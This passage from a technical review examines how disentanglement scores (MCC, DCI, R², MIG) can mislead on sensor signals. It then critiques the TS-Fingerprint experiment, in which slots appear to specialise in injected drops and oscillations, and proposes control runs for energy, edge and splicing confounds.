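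**Correlated factors.** Suppose that a failing sensor tends to produce drops and oscillations together, so that their strengths have correlation ρ. Let each latent hold one factor plus a fraction ε of the other: z₁ = s₁ + εs₂ and z₂ = εs₁ + s₂. Joshi and colleagues derive the correlation between each latent and its main factor as

r = (1 + ερ)/√(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

With ε = 0.5, r is 0.89 when the factors are uncorrelated and 0.99 when ρ is 0.9. The encoder is equally entangled in both cases, and MCC rises only because the factors are more correlated. In the experiments, MCC reached 0.97 for entangled encoders. Injection avoids this problem because deepening the drop by one unit moves z₁ by 1 and z₂ by 0.5 for any ρ.

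DCI disentanglement did the opposite, falling to nearly zero with ten factors at every nonzero level of linear mixing. Joshi and colleagues call this a false negative, since all the factors are still recoverable. A low score is correct if the question is whether drops have their own latent, but it doesn't distinguish a mixed code from one with no information about the factors. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² when factors are correlated, because it hardly changed with ρ. But R² can't detect the mixing, since it stays at 1 for these latents.

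In another test, the encoder kept some of ten independent factors, each perfectly in its own latent, and discarded the rest. MCC stayed at 1.0 even when the encoder discarded nine of the ten. R² fell in proportion to the share of factors kept, to about 0.1, and DCI disentanglement also declined steadily.

The caption of the paper's overview figure names DCI as the score that stays perfect, but in the experiments that score was MCC, and DCI fell. The caption is probably based on a proposition in the appendix, which proves that DCI disentanglement approaches 1 as the number of samples grows without limit. In that limit, no latent has any importance for a lost factor, so the factor drops out of the weighted average. With 1,000 samples, a readout can still find chance patterns for the lost factors, which would explain why the measured score fell.

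That failure also depends partly on how the score is averaged. Joshi and colleagues average over the matched pairs, and one latent forms only one pair. The formula in *CausalVerse* divides by the number of true factors and assumes at least as many latents as factors. Keeping that denominator and counting each unmatched factor as zero would give a score of 0.1. When a code has fewer latents than factors, readers need to know which average its MCC uses.

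An encoder can omit a factor without losing information if the other factors determine it. R² and DCI did not penalise this omission when one factor was the cube of another, but every score penalised it when a factor depended on two others jointly, as voltage depends on current and resistance. The same could happen with injected faults. If a researcher lists the depth, width and area of a drop as three factors, an encoder that captures depth and width has all the information, but could score lower for omitting area.

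Networks usually have more latents than the experiment has factors, and MCC then scores them too low and DCI too high. MCC matches each factor to only one latent. When the encoder spread each factor over several latents without mixing factors, MCC fell from about 0.85 with twice as many latents as factors to about 0.65 with ten times as many, though every factor was still fully recoverable. For linearly entangled encoders, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with one and a half times as many latents as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many. A network with eight single-number latents, tested on two faults, has four times as many latents as factors. Its DCI could therefore be higher than a six-latent network's because of the extra latents rather than better separation.

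**Pure noise.** Finally, Joshi and colleagues replaced the latents with random numbers unrelated to the factors. The score should be near zero in this case, but MCC was 0.83 when there were as many latents as factors and half as many latents as samples.

Noise scores above zero on MCC because of chance correlations. Over n independent samples, the correlation between a factor and an unrelated latent varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. MCC matches each factor with a latent that correlates well with it, and the largest of m such chance correlations is typically about √(2 log m) standard deviations, where log is the natural logarithm. This gives a floor of about √(2 log m / n).

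| Latents per sample | Floor from the formula | MCC of noise in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

The values in the middle column are for ten latents, which means 100, 50, 20 and 10 samples. The 0.83 is hard to explain, because with 20 samples the largest of ten chance correlations averages only about 0.42, and the average MCC can't be higher than that. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to approximations that are loose for small samples, but the 0.42 comes from the exact distribution for normal data, which doesn't rely on those approximations. There is good reason to believe that a floor exists, but its height in this experiment needs checking.

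Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when there is more than one latent per ten samples. But their formula for the chance floor doesn't support a rule based on that ratio, because it depends separately on the logarithm of the number of latents and on the number of samples. Ten latents with 100 samples have a floor of 0.21, while 1,000 latents with 10,000 samples have a floor of 0.04. The floor matters for slot models because each slot is usually a vector. Eight slots of 64 numbers are 512 latents, and with 200 signals the floor is 0.25. *CausalVerse* includes a variant of MCC for codes with surplus latents, which keeps only the best-matching latents before computing the score. This doesn't remove the problem, because chance matches are selected too.

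R² stayed near zero for noise, because a readout that has learned chance patterns fails on signals held back from training. DCI's result depended on the readout. Carbonneau and colleagues got more than 0.3 from noise with a lasso, a linear readout that pushes small weights to zero, even with 20,000 samples, but near zero with a random forest. The few weights that survive the lasso are tiny, but DCI divides each latent's row of weights by its sum, so a single tiny weight in a row looks like specialisation. The simplest protection is to compute the same score on random latents, with the same numbers of latents and samples, and report both. This checks the score itself. Measuring what training added requires an untrained baseline, which is covered later.

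### Faults that occur rarely

All the failures so far came from factors that vary in every sample. Sensor faults are usually rare, and averaging causes problems for rare factors even when there are plenty of samples and no correlation.

Suppose that 1% of signals contain a drop, and that a latent follows the drift but also jumps by two standard deviations of the drift whenever a drop occurs. The latent's correlation with the drift is 0.98, so MCC pairs the two and the latent gets a nearly perfect score. Its correlation with the drop is only 0.20, low enough to dismiss. But injecting a single drop would reveal the large jump.

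Rare combinations are even easier to miss. The two-fault code from the previous section, z₁ = s₁(1 − s₂) and z₂ = s₂(1 − s₁), represents a signal with both faults the same way as a clean signal. If each fault occurs independently in 5% of signals, both occur together in one signal out of 400, and MCC is 0.97. If each occurs in half the signals, MCC is 0.58. The encoder is the same in both cases, so the difference in MCC comes only from the fault frequency, which the experimenter sets when injecting faults.

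Averaging over factors hides failures in another way. MIG and R² divide by each factor's own entropy or variance, so a rare factor counts as much as a common one. But if a network represents seven factors perfectly and misses drops entirely, its average R² is still 0.88. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that a model that fails on a few factors can get the same overall score as one that is mediocre on all of them, and they recommend reporting each factor separately. Separate scores would reveal the missing drops, but not the problem with the two-fault code, which scores 0.97 for each fault taken alone.

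Using the worst case instead of the average, as the interventional robustness score does, helps detect entanglement. Zhang and Sugiyama scored the same constructed encoders with several measures, where 1 is perfect. Their measures take signals that share a factor and compute how far apart the values of the matching latent are. One entangled encoder scored 0.82 with the average distance and 0.19 with the largest. But even a worst-case score can detect entanglement that appears in a rare combination only if the data include that combination.

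The argument against averages here relies more on arithmetic than on published tests. Carbonneau and colleagues drew most of their factors uniformly, so no value was rare, and Joshi and colleagues left out discrete factors, such as whether a drop is present.

### Scores on time series

Most of these scores were developed on images, and signals add further difficulties. The formula for the noise floor requires independent samples, but overlapping windows cut from one recording aren't independent. Ten thousand of them may carry no more information than a few hundred separate recordings, so the real floor is higher than the formula gives. Two unrelated slow drifts can also correlate strongly over a single recording because each moves in one direction for a while.

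Oublal, Ladjal and colleagues (2024) applied the scores to household electricity in *Disentangling Time Series Representations via Contrastive Independence-of-Support on l-Variational Inference*. Their network must separate a home's total consumption into the contributions of appliances such as the oven and the dishwasher. Meters on the individual appliances supply the true factors, so the scores need no synthetic signals here. People tend to run some appliances together, which makes their use correlated, and the researchers varied the strength of this correlation in the training data. They reported DCI and a version of MIG suited to continuous factors.

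They also argue that these scores work poorly on sequences and don't measure whether a latent stays aligned with its appliance as the appliance's consumption changes. Their alternative, the Time Disentanglement Score, compares latents before and after altering the signal, for example by adding noise or masking a stretch. It divides the squared distance between one latent and the altered versions of the others by the latent's variance. Because it requires deliberately changing the input, it is closer to an injection than DCI or MIG is.

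The results are hard to interpret. The main table marks lower DCI as better, but in the standard definition higher is better. Without added correlation, the new method has a DCI of 63.5 and a standard comparison method has 72.4, so which method is better depends on the direction of the scale. An earlier workshop paper, *DISCOV* by Oublal, Ladjal and colleagues, reports many of the same figures under a different dataset name. The new method has a much lower prediction error, at 19.6 against 48.6, but a model can predict consumption well without giving each appliance its own latent.

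### Comparing whole models

Scores are better than injections at covering many factors at once. With six factors and eight single-number latents, one dataset fills a table of 48 entries. The table can reveal a link that nobody thought to test, such as a latent for drops that also follows the drift. It can include factors that an experimenter can measure but not change, like the appliances in somebody else's home. Because the procedure is the same for every network, researchers can also compare hundreds of training runs without the labor of inspecting individual responses.

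Such comparisons hold for the chosen score but may not hold for another. Carbonneau and colleagues trained a standard model with 36 combinations of two settings on each of two image datasets, then ranked the trained models by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were nearly opposite. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, DCI and R² all reliable when the factors are independent, there are as many latents as factors, and there are enough samples. Outside those conditions, a difference in score between two networks may come from their numbers of latents or from the data.

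The scores also cover only the listed factors. Carbonneau and colleagues took a perfect code for eight factors and computed the scores with fewer and fewer of those factors listed. DCI with a random forest and MIG stayed at their maximum. This is useful because nobody can list every factor in real data, but it also means that a latent mixing the drop with an unlisted factor, such as the phase of the slow wave, can score as well as one that encodes only the drop.

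## An experiment with signal drops and oscillations

Li and colleagues tested their network, TS-Fingerprint, with injected faults because they think standard statistical scores often fail to show how latents respond to a specific physiological anomaly. It compresses a medical signal into a fixed set of slots called fingerprint tokens, numbered from FP0. On artificial signals, FP0 corresponded to drops and FP1 to oscillations. They concluded that the network separates independent factors without supervision, and attributed this to a training penalty that keeps the slots different. The experiment partly supports the separation, but it can't show that the penalty caused it.

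Li and colleagues reasonably distrust the scores, since an average can hide a large response to a rare fault. But faults were common in this experiment and the team had injected all of them, so they could have computed the scores as well.

### The slots and the two losses

TS-Fingerprint cuts a signal into short patches and turns each patch into a vector. Each of the network's slots has a learned query vector that determines its attention weight for each patch. For real recordings of any length, the network has eight slots of 128 numbers each. The results for the artificial signals show six slots, FP0 to FP5.

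The first stage of training uses no labels. A decoder rebuilds the signal using only the slots and the position of each patch, so any information about the signal's shape has to pass through the slots. The reconstruction loss, L_rec, is the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt signal.

The other loss penalises slots that resemble one another:

L_div = −½ log det(I + d/(kε²) · FᵀF).

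The columns of F are the k slots, each of length d, and ε is a precision setting. FᵀF contains the inner products between slots. Training minimises L_rec + λL_div, with λ = 0.0001 on the real recordings.

For example, if two slots of length 1 have inner product c, the determinant is (1 + a)² − a²c², where a = d/(kε²). The determinant is largest at c = 0, so the penalty is lowest when the slots are orthogonal. Making the slots longer would also lower the penalty, which is why Li and colleagues assume a fixed length when they prove that the penalty favours orthogonal slots.

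### Orthogonal slots can hold the same factor

Li and colleagues argue that orthogonality makes the slots independent. Their main theorem equates minimising the two losses with maximising the information that the slots carry about the signal, minus λ times the slots' total correlation. Total correlation is the sum of the slots' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and it is zero only if the slots are independent. For Gaussian slots with covariance matrix Σ it equals ½ log(∏Σ_ii / det Σ), which is zero only when Σ is diagonal. The proof then takes Σ_ij to be the average inner product of slots i and j, which makes Σ diagonal if the slots are always orthogonal, and so concludes that such slots are independent.

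This step fails for slots that are vectors. The covariance between two slots of 128 numbers is a table of 16,384 entries, and the average inner product of centred slots is the sum of only 128 of them. That sum can be zero while the slots depend on each other completely. Consider two slots of four numbers:

f₀ = (cos θ, sin θ, 0, 0) and f₁ = (0, 0, cos θ, sin θ).

Both slots have length 1, and their inner product is zero for every θ, so the penalty is as low as it can be for slots of this length. But the slots are duplicates stored in separate planes, and θ can be recovered from either one. If θ is 0° for a signal with a drop, 45° for a clean signal and 90° for one with an oscillation, then either slot is enough to identify the fault, and every fault moves both slots by the same distance. Duplication is still possible if the slots are assumed to be Gaussian. If s is Gaussian, the slots (s,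 0) and (0, s) are always orthogonal but always contain the same number.

Limited capacity could discourage such duplicates, because a slot that repeats another adds nothing to the reconstruction. But eight orthogonal slots in 128 dimensions can have 16 dimensions each, and a slow wave with a few faults takes only a few numbers to describe.

Orthogonality does imply independence under a different definition. *CausalAdv* (2021) considers two linear readouts of a normally distributed representation and proves them independent if their weights are orthogonal under an inner product weighted by the representation's covariance. This condition depends on how the representation varies across signals, whereas L_div compares the slots within one signal. Even independent slots wouldn't guarantee disentanglement in general. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) notes that it also requires assumptions about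 the process that generates the data, in line with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) prove in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that another kind of orthogonality can identify factors. Small changes in different factors must alter the signal in orthogonal directions. The strengths of a drop and an oscillation meet this requirement when the two faults occupy different stretches of the signal, because their effects never overlap. However, the theorem has other conditions, including that all combinations of factor values can occur, which is not met if the two faults never appear in the same signal.

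The coding-rate penalty comes from work on classification. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations via the Principle of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction* (2020) proves that the best codes under its objective place samples from different classes in orthogonal subspaces. That objective uses class labels and has a second term that keeps each class compact. Li and colleagues use only the term that spreads vectors apart and apply it to the slots of a single signal, so the theorem about classes doesn't carry over.

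Even with labels, orthogonality does not determine which factor a code represents. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, trained an image network with the full objective to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training photographs, 95% of each kind appeared against its usual background. The network correctly classified only 10.9% of waterbirds shown on land, which suggests that it relied largely on the background. Zhou and colleagues also prove, for a simple model with two classes, that a code based entirely on such an unreliable feature can come arbitrarily close to the objective's best possible value.

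### The injected faults and the result

The artificial signals were the smooth 1,000-step ones described earlier, in three regimes: clean, with drops, and with oscillations. Li and colleagues generated the background the same way in every regime. In the two faulty regimes, they inserted either drops or oscillations, never both, at several random places in each signal.

They pre-trained the encoder on these signals with the two losses and no labels, then froze it and trained a small classifier on the slots. The type of fault determined the class label. The classifier takes the inner product of each slot f_i with a learned query, turns the results into weights α_i that add up to one, and predicts the class from the weighted sum Σα_i f_i.

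Li and colleagues present the result in two sets of plots. One shows the average attention allocated to each of the six slots in each regime, and a few slots receive most of it. The other overlays each slot's attention on the raw signals and shows FP0's attention concentrated at the drops and FP1's at the oscillations. They infer that the orthogonality constraint drives the network to isolate independent factors, and write that the specialisation "emerges naturally" from their training objective "without explicit supervision". They don't quantify how closely the attention overlaps with the injected stretches or report whether other training runs produce the same pattern.

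### What the labels can explain

Freezing the encoder before training the classifier was a good choice, because it kept the labels from changing what the slots contain. But the labels did shape the classifier's weights, which can make the slots look more specialised than they are.

The duplicate slots f₀ and f₁ demonstrate this. Suppose the classifier learns the query q = (3, 0, 0, 3). Its scores for the two slots are then 3 cos θ and 3 sin θ, which give these weights:

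| Signal | θ | Slot f₀ | Slot f₁ | Weight on f₀ | Weight on f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Clean | 45° | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Oscillation | 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Both slots carry the same information about both faults. A plot of the last two columns would look like clear evidence that f₀ specialises in drops and f₁ in oscillations, but this apparent specialisation comes entirely from the query. Li and colleagues treat sparse weights as a sign of disentanglement, reasoning that a disentangled code should produce them, but in this example an entangled code produces them too.

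The attention plotted over the raw signals may be better evidence. If it comes from the frozen encoder, the labels did not influence it, but Li and colleagues don't specify whether the plots show the encoder's attention alone or combine it with the classifier's weights.

Because the fault type is also the class label, the plots can't show whether a slot represents drops or only helps the classifier identify the drop class. Training with a label unrelated to the faults, such as whether the slow wave starts by rising or falling, would separate the two possibilities. If FP0 represents drops, the encoder's attention for FP0 would still fall on them, but a large weight on FP0 wouldn't help the classifier.

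### Faults that never meet, and faults in the training data

No signal contains both faults, so the experiment can't rule out a code like z₁ = s₁(1 − s₂), which matches s₁ on single faults but fails when the two coincide. The design also makes the faults correlated. If the three regimes are equally common, a drop and an oscillation each occur in a third of the signals and never together, so their correlation is −0.5. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports that existing disentanglement methods failed to separate correlated factors in a study of 4,260 models. This doesn't show that TS-Fingerprint fails in the same way, but it makes the lack of signals with both faults a serious omission.

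Li and colleagues also trained the encoder on the same kinds of faults they later used to test it. A drop that appears several times in a signal adds a lot to the reconstruction error, so the encoder can lower its loss by storing the drop efficiently. The training was "without explicit supervision" in that it used no labels, but the experimenters still influenced what the encoder learned by making two faults major sources of variation in the data. Real sensor dropouts may occur in only a tiny fraction of recordings, in which case an encoder could lower its loss more by using the slots for something else.

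In the appendix, Li and colleagues write that the design "intentionally encourages the emergence of a perturbation-sensitive fingerprint token", and that if one slot consistently dominates the predictions, this reflects specialisation and not a collapse of the code. But a single slot that reacts to any disturbance would be weak evidence for separate factors, since it wouldn't distinguish a drop from an oscillation. If one slot for all faults and one slot per fault both count as specialisation, only a result with no clear pattern could count against the claim.

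### What the penalty adds on real recordings

Li and colleagues didn't report the injection experiment without the penalty, so its result can't be credited to the penalty. They did run that comparison on two sets of real recordings. One contains EEGs from 88 people who were healthy or had Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia. The other contains ECGs from 17,596 people in five diagnostic classes. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and here 100 is perfect:

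| Pre-training | F1 on EEG | F1 on ECG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.80 | 58.52 |
| Reconstruction only | 50.48 | 62.66 |
| Reconstruction and penalty | 51.79 | 63.51 |

The penalty adds 1.31 points on the EEGs and 0.85 on the ECGs. In both cases, reconstruction alone provides about four fifths of the total gain from pre-training. Li and colleagues highlight a 13.1% relative improvement on the EEGs, which is the gain of the full method over no pre-training. Reconstruction alone already achieves a 10.2% improvement over the same baseline.

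The penalty probably makes a real but small contribution. Across five random seeds, the full method's F1 has a spread of 0.74 on the EEGs and 0.34 on the ECGs. If these are standard deviations and the runs without the penalty vary as much, the gains are about three standard errors on the EEGs and four on the ECGs. Other design choices matter as much or more. Li and colleagues report in their conference poster that embedding the input at several scales adds another 1.22 points on the EEGs.

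The number of slots had a much larger effect. With the same masking of the input during pre-training, F1 on the ECGs was 63.5 with eight slots, 56.7 with six and 50.7 with ten. Li and colleagues attribute the fall at ten slots to redundancy, but the penalty is supposed to prevent that. With six slots, the number shown in the injection experiment, F1 was also lower than with eight slots and no pre-training.

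A small effect is plausible because the penalty is weak. With ε = 1 and eight slots of length 1, the log-determinant term, ½ log det(I + 16FᵀF), is 11.3 when the slots are orthogonal and 2.4 when they are identical. Multiplied by λ, the difference is 0.0009. For a signal with variance 1, a complete collapse into identical slots would therefore raise the loss as much as leaving another 0.09% of the variance unexplained, or 0.25% with ε = 0.1. The penalty can still affect which code is learned when several codes reconstruct the signal about equally well.

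Li and colleagues also argue mathematically for the penalty. With a linear decoder, k orthogonal slots can capture the k largest components of the signal's variation, whereas slots that all store the largest component capture only that one. But minimising the reconstruction error already prevents this duplication in the linear case, since storing a component twice leaves a larger error. Reconstruction also doesn't determine which slot holds which component, because any rotation of the components among the slots gives the same error.

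Better classification needn't come from separate factors either. Li and colleagues prove that orthogonal slots minimise the worst-case effect of noise on a linear readout. For two slots of length 1 with an inner product of 0.5, the worst-case effect is twice as large as for orthogonal slots. The duplicates f₀ and f₁ are orthogonal, so they are equally well protected from noise, and the penalty could improve the F1 score without giving any factor its own slot.

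### What the experiment does establish

The design rules out some simple explanations. The faults appeared at random places, so a slot that always attended to the same part of the signal couldn't have followed them. All classes shared the same background recipe, so differences in the slow wave or the noise can't explain the pattern. If the plotted attention comes from the encoder, the experiment shows that a network trained without labels can develop one slot that picks out drops and another that picks out oscillations, on signals like those it trained on. In their lay summary, Li and colleagues claim only that the tokens "can specialize in different signal patterns", which fits this evidence well.

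This experiment partly supports two of the five claims, response and selectivity between two faults. The support is partial because the plots show attention weights, not how much a slot's value changed. High signal energy at a fault or a chance match among six slots could also produce some of the alignment. The experiment doesn't test whether a slot follows a fault as the fault grows stronger or whether removing the slot harms detection. Evidence on real signals has to come from elsewhere, such as the paper's example of an ECG with a heart block.

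Most of the missing runs would be cheap, because the signals are artificial and the network is small:

| Gap | Run that would close it | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The fault type is the class label | Compare slot values for matching signals with and without a fault, using no classifier | Drops move FP0 far more than the other slots, and oscillations do the same for FP1 |
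| The faults never occur together | Inject both into separate stretches of one signal | Each slot responds to its own fault as it does when that fault is alone |
| The encoder trained on frequent faults | Pre-train with faults in 1% of signals, then test with new depths and widths | The same separation appears |
| There is no run without the penalty | Repeat pre-training with λ = 0 over several seeds | The separation is weaker or less frequent |
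| There is no untrained baseline | Run the test on an encoder with random weights | The separation disappears |
| There is one reported pattern | Repeat the full experiment with new seeds | One slot per fault appears in most runs, whatever its number |

The run with λ = 0 is the most important test of Li and colleagues' explanation. If the slots separate the faults equally well without the penalty, the separation comes from the architecture, the reconstruction loss or the data. The matching signals would best test the separation itself, because they would remove the classifier from the measurement.

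### Tests that recover known components

An older kind of experiment also starts from artificial signals, but tests whether the model can recover the parts used to build them. In *Diffusion-TS*, Yuan and Qiao (2024) did this with a model that generates time series. They made 2,000 series of 160 steps from a known trend and seasonal pattern, trained the model on them and plotted its components beside the true ones. The curves looked very similar, and the remainder was close to zero.

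A component in this kind of test is a signal that an experimenter can compare with the true signal at each time step, whereas a slot has no such direct counterpart. However, Yuan and Qiao built the separation into the decoder, which forms the trend from a low-degree polynomial and the seasonal part from the strongest frequencies. The test showed that these restrictions work on suitable data, not that a network discovers trend and season by itself. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Effective Series Decomposition and Components Learning for Time Series Generation*, object that Diffusion-TS splits hidden representations rather than the raw signal, which leaves it unclear whether its components correspond to a recognisable trend and season.

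More recent tests measure the errors instead of relying on plots. In *LGTD*, Sophaken, Rattanakornphan and colleagues (2026) combined three kinds of trend with three kinds of seasonal pattern to make nine artificial series of 2,000 steps, and computed the average absolute error for each component separately. FastRobustSTL, an existing method designed to withstand outliers, had an error of 1.1 for the remainder but about 21 each for the trend and the season. If a method's three parts add up to the signal, the trend and season errors must nearly cancel, so the method put part of the trend into the season or the reverse. Someone who checked only the sum of trend and season against the signal would have missed this mistake.

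The drop and oscillation experiment could use the same crossed design. Each fault could be absent, weak or strong, which would also give nine regimes, four of them with both faults.

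## Signal and selection effects that imitate a specialised slot

Li and colleagues reported that slot 0 reacts to drops and slot 1 to oscillations. Even if labels and classifier weights did not influence this result, the slots may be responding to something simpler than the faults. A drop lowers the local average and adds slow variation, while an oscillation leaves the average nearly unchanged and adds fast variation. Two crude filters, one for slow changes and one for fast ones, would separate the two faults just as cleanly.

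### What else a drop changes

The size of a fault is the easiest property to control. A drop of depth A over L samples adds −A to each sample, so its energy (the sum of its squared values) is A²L. An oscillation of amplitude B over the same L samples has energy B²L/2, because the squared sine averages one half over whole cycles. At equal amplitudes the drop therefore has twice the energy, and a slot that responds only to energy would react more to drops and could be mistaken for a drop detector. The two energies are equal when B = √2·A, or about 1.41A.

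Faults with matched energy still differ in other ways. The table below uses L = 50 and a five-cycle burst. Its last row gives the sum of squared differences between neighbouring samples, which measures how abruptly the fault changes.

| Property of the fault | Drop | Rise of the same size | Drop twice as deep | Drop twice as long | Burst with B = 1.41A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of values | −50A | +50A | −100A | −100A | 0 |
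| Energy | 50A² | 50A² | 200A² | 100A² | 50A² |
| Squared steps | 2A² | 2A² | 8A² | 2A² | 19A² |

If slot 0 follows energy, a drop, a rise and the matched burst all move it equally. If it reacts to edges, a long drop has the same effect as a short one. These comparisons work whatever function of the property the slot computes, because a slot that depends only on energy responds equally to any two faults with the same energy. Doubling the depth quadruples the energy but only doubles the shift in the average. However, the growth of the response with depth is weaker evidence, because a network can easily flatten either curve.

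Injecting rises also helps identify a slot that follows the local average, because it moves one way for a drop and the other way for a rise. But a slot that switches on only when the local average is low would ignore rises, as a true drop detector would. Injecting a gentle sag with the same area as the drop but no sharp edges can distinguish the two. Flipping the sign of an oscillation only shifts the wave by half a cycle, so a slot that follows oscillations should respond the same way to both versions.

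The energy of a fault a, ‖a‖², also differs from the energy it adds to the signal x, which is ‖x + a‖² − ‖x‖² = 2x·a + ‖a‖². Suppose the slow wave runs between −1 and +1 and the drop has depth 2. At a crest, the drop takes the signal from +1 to −1, and the energy doesn't change. In a trough, it takes the signal from −1 to −3, and the energy per sample rises from 1 to 9. The cross term 2x·a nearly vanishes for a fast burst, because the wave hardly changes within one cycle of the burst. For drops, it averages out if they are spread evenly over the phases of the wave.

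The two faults differ in frequency content whatever their amplitudes. A rectangular drop of 50 samples has about 90% of its energy below one cycle per 50 samples, while the burst is concentrated around one cycle per 10 samples. The experimenter can therefore compare each fault with another disturbance in its own frequency range. For the drop, one option is to keep the strength of every frequency and randomise the phases. This produces a slow wobble across the whole window, with the same energy and spectrum but no drop. A slot that reacts as strongly to the wobble as to the drop is responding to slow variation in general.

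Some networks add a confound by rescaling every signal to mean zero and variance one. PatchTST, the forecasting network that Yıldırım (2026) analysed in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, normalises its input this way. A drop of depth 2 over 50 of 1,000 samples lowers the mean of a standardised signal by 0.1 and raises its variance to about 1.19. The normalisation then shrinks the rest of the signal by 8% and lifts it by 0.09, so even a slot that holds only the slow wave will change. The experimenter can measure this side effect by shrinking and lifting a clean signal by the same amounts after the normalisation step and recording how much each slot changes.

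Rescaling also complicates the test with both faults in one signal. Adding the burst shrinks the drop, so the interaction is no longer zero even when each slot follows one fault. Fixing the scale at its value for the clean signal avoids this. The combined test still can't detect a slot that follows energy, because the energies of two faults in separate stretches add up.

### Traces of the insertion

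A slot may also respond to how the experimenter injected the fault. A rectangular drop starts and ends with a jump, which few natural processes produce. Holzapfel and colleagues trained networks to distinguish signals containing a square pulse from those containing a triangle, then used their method, CENDRe, to locate the parts of the signal responsible for the networks' internal patterns. CENDRe gave the most weight to the corners of the square. They suggest that the networks relied on only part of each shape, so a unit that appears to detect squares may mostly be responding to corners.

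Softening the edges of an injected drop is a simple way to check whether a slot follows the drop itself or its sharp edges. If the first and last ten samples of a 50-sample drop follow a cosine ramp, the drop loses a quarter of its energy. Making it 15% deeper restores the energy, but the sum of squared changes between consecutive samples is still only about a sixth of its original value. A slot that follows the drop should respond about as strongly as before.

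Splicing leaves subtler traces. Zumarraga, Kaar and colleagues (2026) built *TS-Haystack*, a benchmark of questions about long recordings, partly by inserting stretches of one recording into another. A visible seam could make the inserted stretch trivial to find, so for wrist accelerometer recordings they shifted each stretch to match the average of its surroundings and blended its ends with a cosine.

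To check for seams, they inserted stretches of the same activity from a different person, so that the content would not reveal the insertion. They trained a classifier to distinguish altered windows from untouched ones. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random altered window above a random untouched one, was 0.499 for two-second windows and 0.490 for three-second ones, where 0.5 is chance.

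This result is reassuring, but the test was fairly weak. With 500 test windows, the data are still compatible with an AUC of up to about 0.55. The classifier applied decision trees to the raw values. These trees compare single samples with thresholds, so they are poorly suited to finding a small jump that can occur anywhere. Zumarraga and colleagues acknowledge that a more expressive classifier might do better. Giving the classifier the differences between neighbouring samples would be an easy improvement.

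The same idea suggests a useful control for fault experiments, called a sham insertion. The experimenter takes a clean stretch from another signal made with the same recipe and inserts it with the code that inserts the faults. Because the stretch contains no fault, any response to it comes from the insertion itself. The control matters most for faults that replace part of the signal, such as a recorded artifact.

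Zumarraga and colleagues didn't splice ECGs or sleep recordings, because the meaning of a stretch depends on what surrounds it. For splicing, they require that once the class of a stretch is known, its surroundings reveal almost nothing more about it. A loose electrode probably comes close to meeting this condition, but an arrhythmia doesn't. An arrhythmia pasted into a regular heartbeat doesn't fit the timing and shape of the neighbouring beats, even if the seam is blended smoothly, so a slot that responds to it might be responding to the mismatch.

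Many encoders cut the signal into patches, so the exact starting point of a fault matters. In PatchTST as Yıldırım used it, patches are 16 samples long and a new one starts every eight samples. A 16-sample drop of size A that starts with a patch fills that patch and half of each neighbour, so the largest shift in any patch average is A. If the drop starts four samples later, it fills three-quarters of two patches and a quarter of two others, and the largest shift is 0.75A. The effect is larger when patches don't overlap, because a drop can then fill one patch or split evenly between two. If every test drop starts at a multiple of eight, a slot that reacts only to completely filled patches will look perfect. The experimenter should test every possible offset and report the response for each.

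The strength of the fault can mislead in both directions. Darban, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed *GenIAS* to generate artificial anomalies for training anomaly detectors. They argue that anomalies which are too subtle amount to wrong labels, because the signal is practically normal, while very large ones no longer fit their context and teach the detector little. Their training loss therefore includes

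max(d(X, X̂) − d(X, X̃) + δ_min, 0) + max(d(X, X̃) − δ_max, 0),

where X is the normal signal, X̂ its reconstruction, X̃ the generated anomaly and d a distance. The left term penalises anomalies that are not at least δ_min further from the original than the reconstruction is, and the right term penalises those more than δ_max away.

Tests of slots need similar limits on fault strength. For a filter tuned exactly to a drop of depth A lasting L samples, the signal-to-noise ratio is A√L/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.1 and L = 50, a drop of depth 0.05 gives a ratio of 3.5, although it would be invisible in a plot. A drop of depth 2 gives 141. A fault this strong may change every slot or push the encoder far outside the signals it was trained on. Varying the strength from barely detectable to the largest realistic fault shows when the slot starts to respond and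 whether other slots respond too.

### Confounders and absent patterns

Holzapfel and colleagues built a confounder into some of their artificial datasets. In one, squares and circles define the two classes, and a triangle also appears in some signals of both. The triangle occurs in 40% of one class and 60% of the other, in half of each, or in 60% and 40%. With the uneven ratios, a network that used only the triangle would be right 60% of the time. For frequencies, they added a third band that was equally common in both classes. Their method kept its ranking against competing methods on the datasets with triangles, but the ranking doesn't measure how much the networks relied on the triangle.

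The same design can be applied to slots. During pre-training, a larger slow wave could accompany 40%, 50% or 60% of signals with drops, and correspondingly 60%, 50% or 40% of signals without them. If slot 0 responds differently to the same isolated drop depending on the ratio used in training, its response to drops depends partly on what usually accompanied them.

Holzapfel and colleagues also noticed that a network can learn the absence of a square as easily as its presence, so for every shape they recorded a second mask covering the parts of the signal without it. A slot may likewise encode the absence of a fault. Its value falls for both drops and oscillations, so an experimenter who looks only at the size of the change may mistake it for a fault detector. Recording the direction of the change and comparing it across faults helps to identify such slots.

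### Chance matches among six slots

With six slots and two faults, drops and oscillations, the strongest slot will usually differ between the faults even if no slot has specialised. If each fault's strongest slot were drawn at random from the six, the two would differ with probability 5/6, or 83%. Under perfect specialisation they would always differ, so observing different slots raises the odds of specialisation by a factor of at most 1.2.

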